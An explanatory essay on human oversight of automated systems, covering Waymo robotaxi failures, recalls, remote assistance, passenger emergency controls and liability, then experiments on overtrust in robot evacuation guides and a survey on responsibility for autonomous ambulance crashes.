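Remote assistants work from the car's cameras and other signals, and do not drive. The only exception is that Event Response staff can move a car a very short distance at very low speed, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Waymo says that remote staff normally help within seconds, and that in most cases the car can continue by itself. When the car does wait for an answer, that decision becomes human-in-the-loop.

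### What a passenger can do

The passenger's main control is a "Pull over" button on the car's screen and in the app. When the passenger presses it, the car looks for a safe spot instead of stopping immediately, and a message confirms this. The software chooses the spot by weighing parking laws, free kerb space, other road users, the type of road and the effect on traffic. It uses the same method when it has to stop because of a fault. A passenger who thinks the software has misjudged the road therefore still depends on the same software to find a place to stop.

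Passengers can also call Rider Support through the screen or the app, report an urgent need for help, sound the horn, or dial 911. Once the car has stopped, they can get out, and the car warns them if a cyclist is approaching the door. Staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. That is quick enough for a problem such as a lost phone, but a car at 65 mph travels more than a mile in 60 seconds.

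In California, passengers under 18 must ride with an adult account holder. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that the company has just extended accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds to a total of eight cities outside California. Some of the people using these controls will therefore be children riding without an adult.

### How often people get hurt

On its safety page, Waymo compares its record with an estimate of what human drivers would have done over the same distance. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

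| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

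The totals in the first two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The table counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require. The human estimate comes from police records and mileage in the same cities. Waymo weights this estimate towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32 per cent that drivers don't report to the police.

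A 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, cited in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also found that Waymo vehicles had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population. It also found 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids, so the age of the cars does not fully explain the gap.

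Empty cars make Waymo's injury record look better, because they have fewer people in them to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among the more serious driverless crashes, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent overall but in 44 per cent of those with a passenger in the car. If we raise Waymo's injury count in the same proportion, its advantage falls from 82 per cent to about 72. This correction is rough, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed, but it suggests that the advantage would remain.

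The estimated crash rate for human drivers also varies widely between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while its own cars had 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human estimates differ. If the San Francisco estimate is too high, the overall reduction is overstated.

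Deaths are too rare to compare. At the national average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this problem and noted that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and the figures count only crashes, so they omit cases such as a car driving past a line of cones towards a road crew without hitting anyone.

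### A wrong answer in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains that the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations. It updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

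On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

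Here the software had stopped correctly and the person's answer undid that, although people usually justify human oversight as a way to catch the machine's mistakes. Passing a bus can kill a child, while waiting another minute behind it does almost no harm. The software could therefore require two signs that agree, such as the agent's answer and its own view of the stop arms, before it ends a protective stop.

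Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo moved and one after. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of Waymo's known violations came after it.

### The San Francisco blackout

Asking a person more often would also risk overloading the staff who answer. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as one where everybody stops and takes turns, but many stood still and asked for help instead. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that the requests overloaded the remote staff. Cars stood still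 for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and people had to clear about 60 of them from the road by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times, and the company suspended the service after the mayor contacted its co-chief executive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Eight or nine agents can keep up on average. If every car meets ten dark junctions in an hour and sends a request at each, the company needs more than 80 agents. Staffing for an ordinary day assumes that cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

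The passengers' helpline failed at the same time. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger, Michele Riva, whose car stopped at a crowded junction a minute from his destination. He tried for about three minutes to reach support, then got out and walked. He thought the car had been right to stop, and for him it probably had been. The stopped cars mostly harmed other people, such as the patient waiting for that ambulance.

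An overload could also slow the response to a crash, because with no driver at the scene, somebody at Waymo has to be free to call 911. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between queueing cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a remote agent in Michigan rang 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

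### Floodwater and construction zones

Other failures involved no wrong answer from a person. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and went on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) says that the flood washed it off the road. Of the four steps of a decision, sensing and diagnosis worked, but the choice was wrong. On faster roads, the software could slow down for such water without stopping.

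Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy kept the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely, but did not change the software to make them stop. The company said in October that it had fixed the problem. On 18 November, it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain, after one car had blocked a flooded junction and another had broken down in a flooded street, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Suspending the service protects passengers well if somebody does it before the streets flood.

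Waymo's software has failed on freeways with passengers on board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo says the software either did not recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it.

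Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in one of the Bay Area cars. He saw the signs, the lights and the police, and the car sped up. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he recalled telling her, "We're dead." Police chased the car until it left the freeway and stopped in a residential street. Slade recognized the danger from the back seat but had no control that would have braked the car at once.

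Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### Getting out on the tracks

A passenger's one effective override in a stopped car is to get out. On 7 January 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026). The passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks, close to another train.

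In November a Waymo stopped on the tracks at a station in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. Mondo, a Bosnian news site citing the local broadcaster CBS8, reports that two passengers saw the gates falling and left the car. The empty car then reversed through a lowered gate, breaking the gate and its rear window. Nobody was hurt in either city. San Diego's transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

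According to Waymo's safety plan, its cars are designed to avoid stopping on rail tracks, even in slow traffic. Once the car had stopped there, reversing through the gate was the right choice, since breaking a gate does less harm than a collision with a train. But the passengers could not know that the car was about to move. They were right to leave given what they knew, although they stepped out onto a railway line, as passengers from broken-down driverless trains sometimes do. Small children or people who need a wheelchair might not have got out in time.

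### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymos entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the vehicles behind them, which is called a *traffic break*. Video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo spread widely.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and announced the ban six days later. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones with people in them, despite corrections Waymo had made since May. It will not lift the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

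Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only areas that had them. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. According to Potter, the company said the encounters on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries and called the incidents "largely isolated".

Waymo's own recall papers make that description hard to accept. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or 11 in under six weeks. Waymo filed this recall on 19 November together with a second one, which followed a collision on 8 May. In that collision, a car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic, and something then blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same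 Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. An update has dealt with the hand signals. Waymo was still working on the software for closed lanes, and its remedy so far is to keep its cars off freeways.

In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". A reasonable objection is that Waymo has a better record than human drivers on city streets, so keeping its passengers off freeways may put some of them in more dangerous, human-driven cars. Nobody can settle this with the published figures, because they don't compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways.

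I think the stronger argument for the ban is that the cars share the same errors.

Seven Waymos misread a row of cones in the same way on a single day in May, and three did on 5 November, whereas a human driver's mistake affects only one car. Waymo can also correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. But violations involving school buses and construction zones continued after the company made corrections. Until a correction works, a ban makes passengers' trips somewhat longer, while another incursion could kill a road worker.

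### Should passengers have an emergency stop?

Slade's ride is a good argument for a button that stops the car immediately. "Pull over" depends on the software's judgement of where stopping is safe, and that judgement is least reliable when the software has misread the road. A passenger may also notice something that the sensors have missed or misclassified.

The two main arguments against such a button are that people could misuse it and that the car may stop in a more dangerous place. Passengers may be drunk, frightened, playing a prank or 13 years old, and somebody threatening a fellow passenger could use the button to stop the car in a deserted street. A car that stops in a freeway lane risks being hit from behind, and such crashes already make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record. Many metro systems have accepted a similar argument for tunnels, where a train continues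 to the next station after a passenger sets off the alarm.

The recent failures divide on the question.

| Failure | Anyone aboard? | What an immediate stop would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus | No | Kept the car waiting, but nobody was there to press the button |
| San Francisco blackout | Yes, in some cars | Nothing, because the cars had already stopped |
| San Antonio flood | No | Kept the car out of the water, if somebody had pressed in time |
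| Bay Area construction zone | Yes | Stopped the car speeding past workers, but left it in a closed lane |
| Phoenix and San Diego tracks | Yes | Left the car on the rails |

The expected-value test gives a rough idea of when the button would be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt stop would prevent harm on five of half a million trips a week, and that passengers press the button in time on three of them. Suppose they also press it needlessly once in 10,000 trips, or 50 times a week. The button is then worth having if each useful stop prevents at least 17 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. That seems likely at 25 mph on a city street, but at 65 mph a needless stop can be fatal, and the button could easily do more harm than good.

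In a sensible design, the button's effect would depend on speed. On slow streets it could stop the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. On a freeway it could slow the car, steer it to the shoulder and put the passenger at the front of the queue for a remote agent. The software could also treat the press as evidence that it has misread the scene. This would not solve everything, because a car that has failed to recognise railway tracks could still stop on them instead of moving clear.

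Letting passengers steer is much harder to defend. They may have no licence, they have not been watching the road, and they would take over at the worst moment, as Bainbridge warned about operators on standby.

### Who is liable

A passenger who only chose the destination is in much the same legal position as a passenger in an ordinary taxi. If the car causes a crash, injured people can sue Waymo for negligence or for a defective product. Waymo developed the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so it has no owner-driver to share the blame with, as Tesla had in the Key Largo case. If another driver runs into the Waymo, that driver is liable in the usual way. This matters because Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle struck the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car struck the one ahead.

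Traffic law needed more adjustment, because it assumes there is a driver to fine. Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles made the owner of the driving system the operator under traffic rules, whether or not that owner is in the car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of non-compliance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes a similar approach.

Passengers can still be at fault for their own actions, such as opening a door into a cyclist's path or grabbing the steering wheel. With an emergency stop button, a passenger might also share the blame if pressing it on a freeway led to a crash behind the car, or might be asked why they did not press it. Any law that requires such a button should therefore protect passengers who use it, or fail to use it, in good faith.

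The remote assistant is now the person most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. In Austin, the agent in Michigan gave a clearly wrong answer to a simple question and bears some of the responsibility. But Waymo decided that a single "No" was enough to send a car past a school bus. A remote assistant has only a camera feed and a question on a screen, whereas Uber's test driver in Arizona had a brake pedal and a view of the road.

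## Robot guides in evacuations: when people follow a machine that is wrong

People leaving a burning building can decide whether to follow a machine's directions, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi can do little except get out. Some roboticists want to station robots in large buildings to lead people to the safest exit, because an ordinary exit sign stays lit even if the route behind it is full of smoke. These robots are still experimental, so researchers have staged emergencies to find out whether people would follow them.

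### A robot in a smoky hallway

Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They told 42 people, mostly students, that a robot would take them to a meeting room to read an article, and did not mention an emergency. The robot had four wheels, two lit arms for pointing and a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot". A hidden researcher controlled it.

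In the main experiment, the robot led 13 people straight to the room. It led another 13 into the wrong room first and circled twice. While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unmarked exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

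All 26 participants followed the robot guide. Robinette had expected those who had seen the robot wander to refuse, so the team tested the other 16 participants with robots that performed worse.

| What the robot did | People | Response in the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the meeting room | 13 | All followed |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | All followed |
| Broke down, or stayed stuck in one place | 10 | 9 followed, 1 went to the front door |
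| Pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stood by the robot, 2 left by the marked exit |

Gizmodo reported the figures for the blocked room. In WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that in total 37 people followed the robot, two stood with it and three went to the front door. Subtracting the other rows from these totals gives the row above the blocked room.

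The two people who entered the dark room had to squeeze past a couch. All six in that group said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. The two who walked out instead could see an obvious sign of trouble, as could the passengers who left a Waymo when they saw railway gates coming down.

Wagner et al. (2018) describe the reasons people gave for following the robot in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were watching the robot. Although 81 per cent agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, Wagner et al. suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

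### Was it overtrust?

Following the robot was not clearly a mistake in the main experiment. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through, and the robot pointed them away from it, so they might reasonably have thought it knew where the fire was. The robot's roundabout route to the meeting room was fairly weak evidence that it did not know the exits. The blocked room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced it, and only two of them went in.

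The participants may also have been obeying the experimenters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and participants' belief that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the researchers thought the robot may have become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure.

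A study of students who did not know they were in an experiment suggests that people do not comply with robots only to obey the experimenter. Wagner et al. report that researchers sent a robot to the locked door of a university dormitory to ask passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals about 80 per cent of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. But holding a door open is an ordinary courtesy, and people may think about it less than they would about escaping a fire.

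### Online, one mistake was enough

The same group had already run similar tests on screen, with very different results. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner paid people online to find their way out of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In the first round, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long route, or stopped where no exit was in sight.

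In one version, with 106 people, participants lost part of a $1 bonus if they escaped slowly. After a bad first round, 70 per cent of those who had used the robot chose it again, although only about half still said they trusted it. Some thought a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious.

In the second version, 129 people had to imagine a real emergency that they would survive only if they got out in time. Only 31 of the 60 people whose robot had failed chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 whose robot had done well. It made little difference whether the robot had been slow or had never reached the exit. About 70 per cent of participants accepted the robot in the first round, compared with 85 per cent in the bonus version, and many of those who refused did not want to trust a machine with their lives.

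Another simulation came closer to the events in the hallway. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a virtual robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to escape. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a marked one was about as close. Among people the robot had led directly, 71 per cent went where it pointed, compared with 24 per cent of those it had led by a detour. Most of the people who ignored the robot went to the marked exit.

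### Why the two settings gave opposite results

The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If only 24 per cent of people would follow a robot that had wandered, the probability of 13 in a row doing so would be about one in 100 million. But a sample of 13 is too small to show that everybody would follow. Even if one person in five would refuse, all 13 would still follow in about one experiment in 18.

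*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people rely on a robot more, perhaps because they can shift responsibility to it. Wagner et al. similarly argue that people in emergencies become passive and accept instructions. However, Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants in the smoke experiment gave it low scores for realism and that several said they had not felt threatened, which makes fear a doubtful explanation for their behaviour.

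Attention seems to me a better explanation for why people followed the robot in the hallway. On screen, the exit sign was clearly visible and the participant had to choose between two directions. In the hallway, a brightly lit robot waved its arms in the smoke, and few people noticed the sign. People who do not know they have a choice cannot weigh the robot's record. Wagner et al. accept that such people may not be deciding to trust it.

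The presence of other people may also have mattered. Online participants were alone at home, while the students were in a university building with an experimenter at the front door. The students were probably also younger than the online participants, whose average age was about 32. Because the settings differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

### People who ignore alarms

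Robots appeal to safety researchers partly because people often ignore warnings. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Robinette told WUSF that people have learned from false alarms not to pay much attention to fire alarms. He thought a robot that approaches people and tells them to leave would be harder to ignore, though people could come to ignore it too if it often gave false alarms.

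Ignoring an announcement can also be the right decision. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people who were leaving to go back to their desks. Those who obeyed trusted the announcement too much, the opposite mistake to ignoring an alarm in the 1993 attack.

People also tend to leave by the door they came in by, even when another exit is closer. In *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time*, participants took 26.6 per cent longer to leave a room when the exit signs were off, though this added only about eight seconds to an evacuation of half a minute. *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, a virtual-reality study of a library fire, found that people were much more likely to take a route if most of the crowd was taking it.

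Wagner describes another group's simulated evacuation in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. Crowds may help to explain the robot's low influence, since that group was studying crowds, whereas Georgia Tech's participants each met the robot alone. In 2021 Wagner knew of no other experiment outside his own group that had tested a physical robot on people evacuating.

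Whether people follow a robot also depends on how it gives directions. Several robots can stand at junctions, each directing people to the next robot, or one can lead them all the way out. Wagner's group compared the two in a virtual experiment, and significantly more people followed a robot that stayed with them. A robot that leads people also has to avoid obstacles, match their pace and notice if they fall behind, and Wagner knew of none that worked outside a simulation.

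### Winning people back after an error

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* also tested whether a robot that had taken a detour could regain people's trust with a short message in a speech bubble. The message was an apology for taking so long, a promise to be a better guide, or the claim "This exit is closer."

Apologies and promises had no significant effect if they appeared straight after the detour. When they appeared during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit, about as many people followed the robot as when it had made no earlier mistake. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" sounds more definite than one about a "next time" that may never come. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises, because the difference between early and late apologies was not statistically significant.

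These results probably make the messages look more effective than they would be in a fire. The researchers excluded 29 per cent of the 450 people with usable answers because those people could not correctly identify the message afterwards. A real evacuation would also include people who overlook the message.

The claim about the closer exit also worked, although it was false. The two exits were about equally far away, and participants did not try to check. A message that restores trust therefore does not necessarily make that trust better calibrated, since the same words would work for a robot that was still faulty.

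Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, found a similar problem outside emergencies. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials or counted bricks. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, played an apology and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44 per cent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's communication, and people's confidence in its competence only partly recovered.

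Robinette would rather have the robot tell people when they should not rely on it. This follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, and it would help when a robot can detect its own fault, such as a dead motor. But a robot with an out-of-date map would not detect the error, and Wagner warns that it could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. He thinks building managers should test the robots every year, as they do other emergency equipment.

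### Who would answer for an autonomous ambulance?

Participants in the robot experiments decided only for themselves, but an ambulance crew is also responsible for a patient. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The survey asked them to imagine working aboard a self-driving ambulance in which nobody had to touch the wheel or pedals, and to choose who would be most responsible if it crashed.

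| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary run | Emergency run |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (62%) | 19 (56%) |
| Maker or driving system | 8 (24%) | 9 (26%) |
| Fire department | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) |

Thirty of the 34 gave the same answer for both kinds of run. On average, the 18 who blamed the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

Respondents' trust in the self-driving ambulance depended much more on the situation. For an emergency run, they trusted it less, were less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and thought it would do less for safety. They worried about how other drivers react to a siren and whether the software could cope, and some thought the job needed human judgement. Their trust in self-driving vehicles generally was already modest, at 3.3 on a seven-point scale.

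Most of these respondents had put themselves in a moral crumple zone before any crash had happened. Some may have been expressing professional duty rather than predicting whom others would blame. One respondent would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

The survey is small, and only one respondent had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle. The questions did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened. Respondents who imagined an emergency brake within reach had much more reason to blame the crew than those who imagined no controls. The questionnaire always asked about the ordinary run first, which may have encouraged people to repeat their answer on responsibility. Yamaguchi works for the Himeji Fire Bureau, and staff may be more willing to accept responsibility when their employer is involved in the survey.

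### What a designer can use

A designer needs to know whether people follow a robot when it is right and refuse when it is wrong. As an invented example, suppose 80 in 100 people would find a safe way out by themselves.

| People out safely, per 100 | Robot right 95% of the time | Robot right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the robot | 80 | 80 |
| Everybody follows it | 95 | 70 |
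| Everybody follows it, except half of those it sends the wrong way | 97 | 82 |

If a robot is very reliable, blind obedience does little harm, and a designer should worry more about people who stay at their desks. Obeying an unreliable robot is worse than having no robot, unless people can spot its worst mistakes. The experiments suggest that people often follow a robot right in front of them, but provide very little evidence on whether they can spot those mistakes, because only six people in the smoke experiment received clearly wrong directions.

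People looked at the robot and missed the exit sign, so designers cannot rely on the sign to redirect people when the robot is wrong. A message is most likely to affect people's choices if it appears while they are choosing. A robot should stop giving directions as soon as it detects a fault, because nine out of ten people followed one that had broken down or was stuck.

The experiments cannot supply a miss rate for a real fire, because ethics boards do not let researchers put people in real danger and *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) rules out tests during actual emergencies as impractical. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality for staging more threatening scenes, but participants know they can take the headset off. Participants also tend to be young. All 56 people in *Beyond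 Collision Avoidance* (2026), a virtual-reality test of how robots should get out of evacuees' way, were between 18 and 34. A care home or hospital would have to plan for people who are older, slower or unable to use the stairs.

These participants had also known the robot for only a few minutes, whereas test pilots learned to trust the F-16's ground avoidance over many automatic recoveries. People who work in a building for years would see its robots in every drill and false alarm, and might come to rely on them or ignore them.

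Ordinary fire drills could fill part of this gap. A large employer could put robots on some floors, chosen at random, and none on others, then compare how long people took to leave and which exits they used. On a few floors, the robot could point to an exit that staff had visibly closed. The participants would not be volunteers trying to please an experimenter, and a drill could include hundreds of them. They would still not be afraid, so the drills would be a better test of habit and attention than of panic.
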